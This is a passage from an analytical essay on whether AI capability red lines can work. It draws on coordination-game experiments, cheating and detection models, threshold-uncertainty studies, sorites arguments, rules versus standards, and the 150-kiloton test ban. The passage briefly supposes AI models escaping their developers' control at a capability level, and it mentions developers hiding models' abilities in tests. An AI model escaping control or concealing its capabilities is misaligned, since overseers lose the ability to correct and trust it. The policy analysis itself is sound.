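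| Game | Payoffs from matching | Player 1 chose conspicuous option | Player 2 chose conspicuous option | Chance of matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skyscrapers | 100 each | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Skyscrapers | 100 and 101 | 61% | 58% | 52% |
| Skyscrapers | 100 and 110 | 50% | 47% | 50% |
| X or Y | 5 each | 76% | 76% | 64% |
| X or Y | 5 and 5.1 | 78% | 28% | 38% |
| X or Y | 5 and 6 | 33% | 61% | 46% |
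| X or Y | 5 and 10 | 36% | 60% | 47% |

A 1% difference in the imaginary payoffs cut the chance of matching from 82% to 52%, barely better than tossing coins. In the paid games, players matched less often than they would have by tossing coins whenever the payoffs differed. The reason they failed to match changed with the size of the difference. When the payoffs were 5 and 5.1, most players chose the option that favoured their partner. When they were 5 and 6, most chose the option that favoured themselves.

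The survey explains this with a model in which people reason only a few steps ahead. They assume that a naive partner would be drawn to the higher payoff, and they respond to that. When the payoffs differ only slightly, they try to match, so they pick what they think the partner wants. When the payoffs differ more, they gamble on their own favourite. The players would have done better with team reasoning, in which each person asks which rule would work best if everybody followed it. They would then have ignored the extra 0.1 and both chosen X.

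Higher stakes may not solve the problem. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) varied the amount of money in games like these. Larger stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the conspicuous option when the payoffs were equal, but made no difference when they were unequal. It is therefore risky to assume that AI rivals will coordinate merely because so much is at stake.

AI developers are very unlikely to have equal payoffs. Suppose one company's model has a 20-hour horizon and another's has a 12-hour horizon. A freeze at present levels would preserve the first company's lead. The second company would prefer a 24-hour limit, which would let it catch up. Both might prefer either limit to an unrestricted race and still fail to agree on one.

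This evidence is also limited because Crawford's players had only two options and couldn't talk. With two options, they would have matched half the time by chance. With ten, chance would give only 10%, so an imperfect focal point could still be a big improvement. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes an experiment by Tavoni and colleagues in which communication helped unequal players. Groups of six had to raise enough money to avoid a shared loss. For the first three rounds, the software made three players pay the maximum and the other three pay nothing, which left the second three richer. Once players could choose freely, the rich still paid much less than the poor. But groups that could also make non-binding pledges were much more likely to succeed, because the rich could signal that they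 would make up the difference. For AI, this suggests that a leading developer should say early what it is willing to give up, instead of relying on a conspicuous line to settle the matter.

### Why a conspicuous line doesn't prevent cheating

In the games so far, nobody gains by leaving the agreed point once the other player is there. But a developer that secretly passes a red line may gain a lot. That situation is closer to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, but both do worse if both cheat than if neither does.

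Suppose two developers play such a game round after round. In each round, a developer either keeps to the line or passes it. The condition for keeping to the line uses five quantities:

- T, the temptation, is what a developer gets in a round by passing the line while its rival keeps to it.
- R, the reward, is what each gets if both keep to it.
- P, the punishment, is what each gets if both pass it.
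- δ (delta), between 0 and 1, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now.
- q is the probability that the rival detects a breach in the round in which it happens.

A developer does best when it passes the line while its rival keeps to it (T), next best when both keep to it (R), and less well when both race (P). It does worst when it keeps to the line while its rival passes it. If either developer detects a breach, both race in every later round.

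A developer that cheats once gains T − R immediately. With probability q the rival finds out, and the cheat then loses R − P in every later round. Those losses, discounted back to the present, add up to δ(R − P)/(1 − δ). Cheating doesn't pay if q times this sum is at least as large as the immediate gain. Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives

δq(R − P) ≥ (1 − δ)(T − R)

A developer that plans to cheat in every round until somebody catches it faces exactly the same condition.

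Take T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and δ = 0.8. The right-hand side is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, and the left-hand side is 0.8 × q × 2 = 1.6q. The agreement holds only if q is at least 0.25, so each developer has to catch at least one in four of its rival's breaches. If each catches only one in five, both have a reason to cheat, even if they agree on where the line is.

The required q rises quickly if cheating becomes more attractive or the future matters less:

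| Case (R = 3, P = 1) | T | δ | Lowest q that works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 5 | 0.8 | 0.25 |
| Larger gain from cheating | 9 | 0.8 | 0.75 |
| Even larger gain | 12 | 0.8 | None, since it would have to exceed 1 |
| Future worth less | 5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The lower rows may apply to recursive self-improvement. A developer might believe that crossing the line first would give it a permanent lead. It would then expect a very large T and care little about later rounds, because it would expect to have won by then. Even perfect detection might not deter such a developer unless its rivals or a government could stop it before it benefited. The condition must also hold for each developer separately. If the leader's temptation is 5 and the follower's is 9, an agreement with a 50% chance of detecting each breach will restrain only the leader.

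A focal point therefore helps developers choose among agreements that would hold anyway. Suppose inspectors would catch half of all breaches at level 6 of the ten levels but only one in ten at level 3. With the numbers above, the developers could sustain a limit at level 6 but not at level 3, even if everybody found level 3 the more obvious choice. Breaches of capability red lines are likely to be hard to detect, because a company can keep a model in-house and a model may fail a capability test only because the testers elicited its abilities poorly. A company that wants to cross the line also has little reason to test its own model thoroughly.

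A clear line can still help with enforcement by reducing false accusations. Suppose each round carries a probability f that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated, which ends the agreement. Each side then gains less by keeping to the line, since the agreement may collapse anyway. In the example, the required q rises from 0.25 to 0.25 + 2f, so with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the rival has to catch 35% of breaches instead of 25%. A rule against "unduly" increasing an AI system's power would probably cause more false accusations than a rule against running a copy on an outside server.

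The example also assumes a harsh punishment. If the rival raced for only one round and then forgave the cheat, the cheat would lose at most 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, less than the 2 it gained, so even certain detection wouldn't deter it. Schelling gives a reason the response to a breach might last longer. He argues that enemies may respect a limit in war because, once they have broken it, they can't be sure of finding a new one in time. If developers believed this about a red line, they would have more reason to avoid a breach, since they would expect it to start a long race. But they might also expect to negotiate a new line at a higher level, and then they would have less to fear from breaching the first.

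### When nobody knows where the danger starts

Fear of a catastrophe can partly replace detection. If everyone knew that disaster would follow as soon as a model reached a certain capability level, no developer would want to reach it, and inspectors would have little to do. Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* makes a similar argument about climate change. When countries know where the catastrophic threshold is, the threat of crossing it in effect enforces the agreement.

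Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested the idea on 400 participants in groups of ten. Each player could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and up to ten more at €1, and contribute them to the group. Every contributed chip earned each player €0.05, but if the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. There were only 100 cheap chips, so the group needed at least 50 expensive ones to avoid the loss. An equal share was 15 chips, and this was by far the most common contribution when the players knew the threshold.

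Eight of ten groups avoided the loss when they knew both the threshold and the size of the loss. All ten avoided it when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all ten groups failed, contributing only 77 chips on average. Another ten groups, who knew neither the threshold nor the size of the loss, also failed.

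Uncertainty about the threshold also made pledges less reliable. Before contributing, all players could propose a group target and pledge an amount. When they knew the threshold, 98% gave at least what they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they proposed higher targets, averaging 166 chips, but 82% gave less than they had pledged. Governments and companies that announce ambitious AI safety goals may also fall short of them if they can't tell how much restraint is enough.

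Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, worked out how much uncertainty a group can tolerate. An expensive chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the person who buys it, so its net cost is €0.95. If the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere in a range W chips wide, the last chip reduces the chance of the €15 loss by 1/W. It is therefore worth buying only if 15/W is at least 0.95, which means that W can be at most about 15.8. They tested this with five ranges and 500 participants:

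| Threshold | Width of range | Groups of ten that were certain to avoid the loss | Players who kept their pledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 | 18% |

The first and last rows match the 2012 results and may come from the same games, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation. In the 145–155 games, the other six groups had at least a 30% chance of escaping the loss. In the 140–160 games, every group suffered the loss. As the theory predicted, cooperation broke down somewhere between a range of 10 and a range of 20.

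The danger point for AI is far less certain than any of these ranges. Experts can't say whether loss of control becomes likely at a time horizon of a day or a year, or whether time horizon is even the right measure. The players also knew that every value in the range was equally likely, whereas nobody knows the odds for AI. In a similar experiment, cooperation suffered most when players didn't know the odds.

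AI also differs from the game in ways that could make restraint easier or harder. In the experiment, the group's total decided the outcome, but a single AI developer might cause a catastrophe alone. A developer would then add to the risk by going one step further, which gives it a reason to stop, but a weaker one if it expects a rival to take the same step anyway. The losses could also be much larger. With a loss of €100 instead of €15, the formula would allow a range of about 105 chips, enough to cover the widest range in the experiment. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe to kill everyone might therefore stop despite enormous uncertainty. But a developer who thought there was only a one-in-ten chance that the danger was real would treat that €100 as €10, and the tolerable range would shrink to about 10.5 chips.

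An agreed red line could partly solve this problem, because people can choose where to put it and attach a penalty to crossing it. Every developer would then know which capability level triggers the penalty, even if nobody knew which level was dangerous. Barrett and Dannenberg recommend something similar for climate change. When the threshold is too uncertain for fear of crossing it to restrain countries, they argue, countries need to enforce limits themselves, for example through trade restrictions.

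The penalty would have to be large enough, though, and inspectors would have to measure models accurately. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 extended far above and below 24 hours. With a test that imprecise, a developer near a 24-hour line would not know whether the next small improvement would trigger the penalty. It would be in much the same position as the players who didn't know the threshold, and could easily decide that one more step was worth the risk.

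Better evidence about the danger could arrive later, for instance after a serious incident. Hurlstone and colleagues tested what happens when uncertainty shrinks halfway through a game. They put 240 people into groups of six, gave each player $40 and let them contribute towards a group threshold over ten rounds. Players in groups that fell short lost 90% of the money they had left. Some groups knew from the start that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of these got a surprise warning in round six that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to between $108 and $132 increased cooperation and made groups less likely to fall short, but not reliably. Narrowing it to between $84 and $156 did not help. A warning about AI might therefore have to be very precise to change behaviour, and it would come after developers had spent years racing.

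## Is every cutoff on a continuous scale arbitrary?

Objections to a limit such as 24 hours on time horizons usually start from the fact that nothing special happens at 24 hours. One complaint is that a regulator can't justify treating a 24-hour model differently from a 25-hour model, because the two hardly differ. Another is that any line on such a scale will ban some harmless systems and permit some dangerous ones. Critics also doubt that the line will stay in place, since it could just as well have been drawn elsewhere and anyone who wants to cross it can ask to move it a little. These complaints are separate, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

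### When neighbouring models hardly differ

The complaint about neighbours is a version of the sorites paradox. One grain of sand is not a heap, and if adding a grain never turns something that isn't a heap into one, a million grains are not a heap either. In the AI version, hardly anybody wants to ban a model that can do one-hour tasks. If an extra minute can never make an acceptable model unacceptable, then after about 120,000 extra minutes, a model that can do a year of full-time work is still acceptable.

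The same argument works backwards. Someone could start with a model that everybody considers too dangerous, shorten the tasks it can do by a minute at a time, and conclude that governments should ban a model that can only do one-minute tasks. Since the argument supports both conclusions, it isn't a good reason for either.

Asgeirsson, in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*, explains why the paradox makes a poor slippery slope argument. A philosopher can deny that small steps never matter, deny that the conclusion follows, or accept the absurd conclusion, and none of these helps somebody who wants to forbid the first step. Rejecting the starting point doesn't help either, because by the same logic nothing would be acceptable. Asgeirsson thinks some slippery slope arguments are respectable, but only when they rest mainly on evidence about the likely consequences of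 a decision.

According to Asgeirsson, the philosopher Larry Temkin thinks the paradox treats insignificant differences as no difference at all. One more minute makes at most a tiny difference to how dangerous a model is, but 120,000 tiny differences can add up to a large one.

So it can make sense to permit one end of the scale and ban the other. This still leaves two nearly identical models on opposite sides of the line, which looks unfair, but vaguer wording doesn't solve that problem. Asgeirsson describes an example from the legal philosopher Timothy Endicott, in which the law requires prosecutors to bring defendants to trial "within a reasonable time". One more day never makes a reasonable delay unreasonable, yet courts have to dismiss some cases and hear others, so somewhere they will treat two almost identical defendants differently. If a government banned "dangerously capable" models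 instead of models above 24 hours, it would still have to permit one model and ban another much like it, and developers would find it harder to predict which.

Endicott adds that a precise law can also be arbitrary if it is disconnected from the reasons for having it. This is a more serious worry for capability red lines. If time horizon turned out to have little to do with danger, a 24-hour limit would be arbitrary even if everyone could measure time horizon perfectly.

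The usual reply to the complaint about neighbouring cases is that a government can justify having a line without justifying its exact place. Many countries let people vote at 18, although nobody suddenly becomes wiser at that age. A good reason to have some age limit is that officials would otherwise have to judge each person's maturity, and they could turn away people they expected to vote against them. Evidence about teenagers might narrow the choice to a few years, but within that range the government just has to pick. Similarly, a government can set a speed limit of 30 miles per hour without showing that it is better than 29 or 31.

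This is a good reply, but voting ages and speed limits are easier to defend than capability red lines. A mature 17-year-old only has to wait a year, whereas a developer with a harmless model just over the line may never be allowed to use it. Drivers can check their speedometers, but developers can't measure a time horizon nearly as accurately. And a driver slightly over the speed limit usually gets a small fine or a warning, while a developer slightly over the red line would face the full ban.

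### How far off a line can be

A simple calculation shows how much the exact place matters. The numbers are invented for illustration and are not estimates for AI.

Suppose the best place for a line is at capability level L*. Putting it at L instead costs ½k(L − L*)², where k determines how quickly mistakes become expensive. Because the formula squares the distance, small mistakes cost very little and large ones cost a lot. Having a common line, wherever it is, is worth B, for instance because rivals stop racing past it. A line is better than no line if

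½k(L − L*)² < B

which is the same as saying that its distance from L* is less than √(2B/k). With k = 2 and B = 9, this distance is 3 units. If L* is 10, any line between 7 and 13 beats having none:

| Line at | Cost of misplacing it | Value compared with no line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 or 11 | 1 | 8 |
| 8 or 12 | 4 | 5 |
| 7 or 13 | 9 | 0 |
| 6 or 14 | 16 | −7 |

Moving the line from 10 to 10.5 loses only 0.25, less than 3% of the value of a common line. Two governments that spend a year arguing over that half unit could easily lose more from the delay than either would gain by getting its preferred line.

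The result depends heavily on B, which comes from rivals keeping to the line. If weak inspections reduced B to 1, the line would have to be within one unit of the best place. So anyone who defends an arbitrary line for its coordination value needs to show that it would produce some coordination.

Uncertainty about L* also affects whether a line is better than none. Suppose experts' best guess is right on average but has a standard deviation of σ units. A line at the best guess then has an expected loss of ½kσ², which is σ² when k = 2, so it beats no line only if σ is less than 3. If the negotiators chose a line 2 units away from the best guess because it was more conspicuous, the expected loss would be 4 + σ², and σ would have to be below about 2.2. As uncertainty grows, negotiators can move the line less far toward a round number before it becomes worse than no line.

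The calculation also assumes that everybody has the same L*. Suppose one developer thinks the best place for the line is 10 and another thinks it is 14, with k and B as before. The first would accept anything from 7 to 13 and the second anything from 11 to 17, so both prefer a line between 11 and 13 to none. At 11 the first developer gains 8 and the second gains nothing, and at 13 the gains are reversed. They might settle on 12, which is halfway and gives each a gain of 5. If the second developer's best place were 18, the problem would be more a conflict of interest than arbitrariness, because their ranges wouldn't overlap and no line, however conspicuous, would be good for both.

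Finally, harm might not grow smoothly. Suppose models become able to escape their developers' control at level 11. Under the formula, lines at 8 and 12 are equally good, but only the line at 8 would prevent an escape. The line at 12 could even be worse than no line if developers treated it as permission to go that far.

### Safety margins

The usual precaution against a sudden jump is to set the line well below the level where the danger is likely to begin. This safety margin has to cover uncertainty about that level, errors in measuring models, and any progress developers make between tests.

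For AI, the margin could be very large. Suppose a government was sure that the danger started at a time horizon of 24 hours and wanted to keep every model below it. The upper end of the confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 was 5.5 times METR's estimate, so a government relying on a test this imprecise would have to stop any model that measured above about 4.4 hours. If it tested only every 3.6 months, the time it takes horizons to double at the recent pace, it would have to halve the limit to about 2.2 hours. Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, would have exceeded both limits. More precise or more frequent tests would allow a smaller margin.

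A margin gives regulators a reason to set the cutoff low, but how low depends on how they compare the two possible mistakes. Suppose that missing a dangerous model is H times as bad as stopping a harmless one, and that a particular model has a probability p of being dangerous. Stopping it is the better choice if pH is greater than 1 − p, which means p is greater than 1/(1 + H). A government that sets H at 99 should stop any model with more than a 1% chance of being dangerous, while one that sets H at 9 should wait until the chance is above 10%. The two governments could want different margins even if they agreed on all the evidence.

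Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, treat this as one of three value judgments behind any acceptable level of risk. The others are how to weigh harms against benefits and how much the cost of precautions should count. These judgments are controversial, but people can give reasons for them, so they are not arbitrary in the way a coin toss is.

### Rules that get some cases wrong

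Widening the margin increases the number of harmless systems the line will ban. Even without a margin, the line would ban some harmless systems and permit some dangerous ones. A 24-hour limit would ban a bookkeeping model that could work for 30 hours, and permit a model that could work for only 10 hours but was unusually good at virology. Lawyers call such a rule overinclusive in the first case and underinclusive in the second.

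One alternative to a fixed cutoff is to forbid "unreasonably dangerous" systems and let a regulator or court decide about each one. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, compares this kind of standard with a rule. With a rule, such as a speed limit, lawmakers decide what is forbidden before people act. With a standard, such as a duty to drive safely, much of that is decided afterwards, when somebody judges what a driver did. Rules usually take more work to write, because lawmakers have to settle the details in advance. Standards take more work to use, because people have to guess how a court will interpret them and the court has to interpret them in each case.

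The more often a law applies, the stronger the case for a rule rather than a standard. Suppose a capability rule costs $50 million to write and $1 million to apply to each model, while a standard costs $5 million to write and $4 million to apply. The rule costs $45 million more to write but saves $3 million per model, so it becomes cheaper after 15 models. Speed limits apply to millions of drivers, but only a few companies build the most capable AI models. If progress also made the rule outdated every year, the government might have to rewrite it before the savings covered the extra $45 million. On administrative cost alone, the case for a capability red line is much weaker than the case for a speed limit.

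Kaplow's other argument for rules better supports red lines. When people can easily find out what a rule requires, they are more likely to follow it than a standard whose content they will only learn later. This matters most when the harm is irreversible. A court can punish a careless driver after a crash to warn others, but a ruling that an AI system was unreasonably dangerous would help little after the system had escaped. A regulator could avoid this problem by judging each system before the developer built it, but would then depend on the developer for much of its information. The developer would have a reason to exaggerate the system's benefits and the losses from stopping.

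A standard also needs a judge whom everyone accepts. Companies in one country can appeal to the same courts, but the United States and China have no common court that both would trust. Under a vague standard, each government would probably judge its own companies leniently and the other's harshly. Brewer and Miller's *A Redline for Iran?* quotes an American envoy who warned that the United States would not "sit idly by" if Iran's nuclear advances got "too close for comfort". The phrase left the United States free to decide later what was too close, but it didn't tell Iran where to stop.

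Rules don't have to be crude, though. Kaplow separates when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule written in advance could have one limit for general models, a lower one for models trained on virology data, and an exemption for bookkeeping. It would make fewer mistakes than a flat 24-hour limit, which is wrong about many systems because it is so simple. But it would also be a worse focal point, because it would be harder to remember and negotiate, and developers would have an incentive to describe their models as bookkeeping software.

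### Moving the line a little at a time

A well-placed, clearly written line can still fail to last. Critics can point out that the next small step is harmless, and they may be right each time. Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012) uses a thought experiment about Gandhi to explain when this becomes dangerous. Somebody offers Gandhi $1 million to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to murder. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be very peaceful. He might be willing to take five such pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth cares a little less about staying peaceful than the original did. If each version of Gandhi is comfortable with becoming 5% more murderous, he will keep taking pills until he is a killer.

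Alexander's solution is a "Schelling fence", an arbitrary point that Gandhi commits to in advance. He could swear to take only five pills, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who will destroy them if Gandhi takes a sixth. The number five has no special merit, but committing to it lets Gandhi safely keep $5 million. Without a fence, he should probably refuse even the first pill.

The fence works by changing the choice a person thinks he faces. Alexander describes playing a computer game late in the evening with work the next day. At midnight, another ten minutes always seems worth it, and at 12:10 it seems worth it again. If he decides earlier to stop at midnight, he can tell himself that the alternative is playing all night. If he has already reached 12:01, he will find it harder to commit to 12:10, because it is a less natural place to stop.

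This is a good answer to the claim that an arbitrary line can't hold, because it gives people a reason to defend a line that has no other merit. But it depends on conditions that may not apply to AI. Alexander thinks slippery slopes exist where a policy changes people's willingness or ability to oppose later policies. That seems plausible for AI developers, since a company that releases a more capable model earns more money to spend on lobbying, and its customers come to depend on the model. The fence also needs a credible commitment, like the one Gandhi makes by leaving his valuables with a friend, and a company that merely announces a limit hasn't made one.

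In a similar puzzle from the philosopher Warren Quinn, as Asgeirsson describes it, a person wears a device that gives electric shocks, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each step up is too small to feel and earns the person $10,000. Every step looks worthwhile, but at 1,000 the person would gladly give back all $10 million to return to 0. Quinn concludes that the person should choose a stopping point in advance and keep to it, even if going further later seems better. Sergio Tenenbaum and Diana Raffman disagree that the person needs a fixed point. They think someone who wants enough money and a fairly painless life may stop anywhere within a vague range.

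The vague range may be good enough for one person, who only has to stop somewhere. Rivals need to stop at the same place, which is a reason to prefer Quinn's fixed point. But the person in the puzzle knows from the start what each setting feels like, whereas AI developers learn as they go and could discover that a capability is safer than they had feared. Refusing ever to move the line would then be a mistake. An agreement could allow for this by specifying in advance what evidence would justify a change and who would judge it, so that a company couldn't get an exception just because it had reached the line.

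Fences can also help groups defend each other. Alexander imagines a country with 51 small religions, each followed by 1% of the population, and 49% atheists who hate them all. If the other religions let the government ban three of them, the atheists outnumber the remaining 48%. The religions would have done better to defend every religion from the start. Similarly, AI developers who all want a limit might oppose even a harmless exception for any one of them, because they could no longer be sure where the others would stop.

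This kind of firmness can block good policies. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh, in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, points out that people may oppose the best policy because they fear it will lead to a worse one. A government might refuse to let a hospital use a 25-hour model, even if everyone agreed this was safe, because it expected other requests to follow. Volokh also argues on the blog that one decision can make another more likely in many ways, several of which have little to do with people getting used to things. A government that wants to know whether an exception is dangerous therefore has to ask what would make the next one harder to refuse.

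There is some evidence that moving a line makes governments less credible. The American Interest's *Why red lines are a bad idea for dealing with Iran* (2012) argued that the United States, Israel and other governments had damaged their credibility with both Iran and the Gulf states by repeatedly shifting their red lines on Iran's nuclear programme. This evidence is weak because it is a commentator's judgment about a crisis that was still continuing.

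Altman (2015), in *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis*, suggests that unclear lines cause more trouble than badly placed ones. He studied the Berlin blockade and the Cuban missile crisis, and collected data on every land grab since 1918. Two-thirds of them targeted a grey area, either an island awkwardly placed between two countries or an ambiguous stretch of border. In his case studies, states looked for such weaknesses and took as much as they could without openly crossing the other side's line. The two-thirds figure fits the case studies, but it doesn't prove that ambiguity encourages land grabs, since states may be more likely to quarrel over grey areas in the first place. For AI, these findings suggest that the definition of the test could matter more than whether the limit is 20 hours or 24.

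Manheim (2026), in *Smokey this is not nam or already over the red line*, argues that companies have already crossed proposed red lines for AI. For example, people once proposed keeping AI agents from acting independently on the internet, but companies now sell agents that do this, and the debate has moved on to permissions and monitoring. He says people typically start arguing about definitions only after a company has deployed a capability. In the comments, he compares this to a reservoir where somebody keeps lowering the sign that says not to drink below this line. He thinks each ignored line makes the next one less useful.

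Karl von Wendt, whose earlier post on red lines Manheim criticises, replied that the failure of past lines doesn't show that lines are useless, any more than a murder shows that criminal law is unnecessary. Manheim and von Wendt disagree less than this suggests, since both want enforcement. Most of the lines Manheim lists had no penalty, so they are weak evidence of how well a line with a serious penalty would hold. They do show that an arbitrary line with no penalty is easy to move.

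### Graded requirements

A government could avoid a single cutoff by making requirements stricter as capability grows. Suppose the full set of safety requirements costs a developer $1 billion. Under a single cutoff, a developer saves the whole $1 billion by staying just below the line, which is a strong reason to hide a model's abilities in tests. If the requirements are instead phased in over ten equal steps, staying below the next step saves only $100 million. Models with similar capabilities are also treated more alike, and a misplaced step does less damage than a misplaced cutoff.

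Many industries already use something like this. Koessler and colleagues describe a common scheme with two thresholds. Risk above the upper threshold is unacceptable whatever it costs to reduce. Between the two, a company must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which usually means taking precautions until their cost is grossly disproportionate to their benefit. Below the lower threshold, it doesn't have to reduce the risk further. In the British nuclear industry, a member of the public's risk of death is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

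The middle zone makes the exact position of the upper threshold less important, because companies have to reduce risk well before they reach it. But someone still has to choose both thresholds and decide what counts as "grossly disproportionate", a phrase that critics find vague. With ten steps, negotiators would have to agree on ten numbers. A graded scheme without a ban at the top would let developers build anything if they took the required precautions. If the top step is a ban, the scheme contains a red line, and negotiators still have to decide where to put it.

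The public would also find it harder to notice a violation. A newspaper can easily report that a company has built something forbidden, but few readers would care that it had applied the step 6 requirements to a model at step 7. Rivals would have a similar problem, since they would need to check how well the other side followed a long list of requirements.

### Triggers based on the rate of change

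Another option is to require a response when capabilities rise too quickly, whatever level they have reached. Anthropic's threshold of twice the earlier pace of progress is an example. With this kind of trigger, no one has to decide which capability level is dangerous. It also fits the worry that AI will improve faster than people can adapt.

Comparing one model with the next also avoids some measurement errors. If a test always overestimates time horizons by a factor of two, it gets every level wrong, but the ratio between two models' time horizons is still correct.

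But somebody has to choose the rate, the starting point and the measurement period. The jump from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 amounts to doubling every two months. A trigger set at a three-month doubling time would have gone off, even though one pair of uncertain estimates is poor evidence of a lasting change. Averaging over a year would give the regulator a more reliable answer, but it might come too late. Developers could also spread their improvements over several releases to avoid the trigger.

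More importantly, a limit on the rate of progress doesn't limit how capable systems eventually become. Suppose governments allowed time horizons to double every six months, much slower than the recent pace. Starting from 27 hours, models would reach about 27,600 hours in five years, or nearly 14 years of full-time human work. A rate trigger can allow more time for research and regulation, but it can't replace a red line for someone who thinks systems above a certain level should not exist.

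### Limits on risk

Capability is only a stand-in for harm, which is what people really care about. Koessler and colleagues therefore discuss risk thresholds, which limit risk directly. For example, a threshold might prohibit an AI system from raising the probability of a certain amount of damage from cybercrime by more than a set number of percentage points. Unlike a capability limit, this accounts for factors such as how many criminals have access to the system and how well their victims can defend themselves. Regulators could also apply the same risk limit to different dangers, whereas separate capability limits for hacking and biology might accidentally allow very different amounts of risk.

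Risk thresholds seem less arbitrary than capability thresholds, but other industries have not found an obviously correct number. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranged from 1 in a million, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to 1 in 100 billion, in Swiss rules on fixed installations and tunnels. Most regulators seem to have copied their thresholds from other industries or countries, and few did a systematic cost-benefit analysis. American rocket launches once had a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers. When the regulator combined them, it replaced the total of 90 in a million with 100 in a million, apparently because it preferred a round number.

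The choice of baseline can bring back the sorites problem. For dangers that already exist, such as cyberattacks, Koessler and colleagues usually prefer to measure how much risk an AI system adds. But they note that it is unclear whether the baseline should be a world without AI or one with the systems already on the market. Suppose a regulator chose the second option and let each new model add half a percentage point to the probability of a disaster. After 20 releases, the probability could have risen by 10 points without any developer breaking the rule. Measuring from a fixed date would prevent this, though someone would have to choose the date and divide the permitted risk between companies.

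The biggest drawback is that nobody can estimate these risks reliably. There have been few incidents, companies know more about their models while governments know more about terrorists, and experts have to fill the gaps with judgment. A company that wants to release a model also has an incentive to produce a low estimate. Regulators could make this harder by asking outside experts to estimate each step towards an attack separately. They still couldn't check the result by direct measurement, and rival governments would have even less reason to trust each other's estimates.

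For these reasons, Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could cause harm and which capabilities would make the risk too high. The resulting threshold would still be uncertain, but the company could explain why it chose that threshold and what evidence would change it. Koessler and colleagues would also let a company keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if the company has good reasons to distrust the risk estimate, or if the capability is very useful. That may be sensible for a company's own policy, but a rival government would have trouble telling whether the company was making a sound judgment or an excuse.

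## How arbitrary limits have fared in arms control

Rival governments have argued over arbitrary limits on weapons since the 1950s. Some of the best-known numbers in arms control were picked because they were convenient, and one of them changed overnight during a summit. Several of these limits have lasted for decades anyway. When limits had problems, where exactly the line was drawn was rarely the main reason.

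### The 150-kiloton limit

In July 1974, President Nixon and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. According to *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993), the head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow. Before the Soviets could respond, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger raised the figure to 150 because he had learned overnight that the defense secretary would accept nothing lower. Foreign seismic stations could easily have monitored any of the three limits. The United States probably settled on the Pentagon's number because it interfered least with American weapons work.

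The limit did not apply until 1976. In the meantime, the United States tested warheads at two to seven times the limit and assumed that the Soviet Union was doing the same. A capability red line with a distant starting date could set off a similar rush.

Each country checked the other's tests from abroad. Seismic stations recorded the first waves to arrive from an explosion, called P waves, and analysts averaged the readings into a magnitude M. They then worked out the yield q, in kilotons, from

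M = A + B log q + bias correction

A and B come from earlier explosions of known yield, and the bias correction allows for differences in geology. Hot rock under the Nevada test site weakens P waves, but the rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan does not, so a Soviet test looks bigger than an American test of the same size. The United States learned how large this effect could be in 1965, when it set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska and the Nevada formula gave a yield of 300 kilotons.

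American officials considered the estimates accurate to within a factor of two, which means that 95% of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. A country that tested exactly at the limit would seem to break it about half the time. To reduce that risk to 2.5% per test, it would have to keep its tests to 75 kilotons. Even then, there would be about a 22% chance that at least one of ten tests appeared to exceed 150. Because designers can't predict a bomb's yield exactly, the negotiators had also agreed on a "whoops" clause, which permitted one or two slight, unintentional breaches a year.

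When the limit took effect, the US Air Force's monitoring centre began reporting Soviet tests well above 150 kilotons. Its scientific panel agreed in 1977 that the estimates needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction the data suggested, to avoid underestimating Soviet tests. The smaller correction made false accusations more likely. From 1981 to 1990, American administrations repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. With the best estimate of the correction, a few Soviet tests still appeared to exceed the limit, but random error could explain all of them.

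The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* disputed the correction, arguing that the Carter administration had introduced it to avoid confronting the Soviet Union over tests that seemed to be around 300 kilotons. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the accusations against the Soviet Union on a failure to account for geology. I find Evernden and Marsh more convincing, because the Alaskan explosion had shown the need for a correction twelve years before Carter's officials adopted one.

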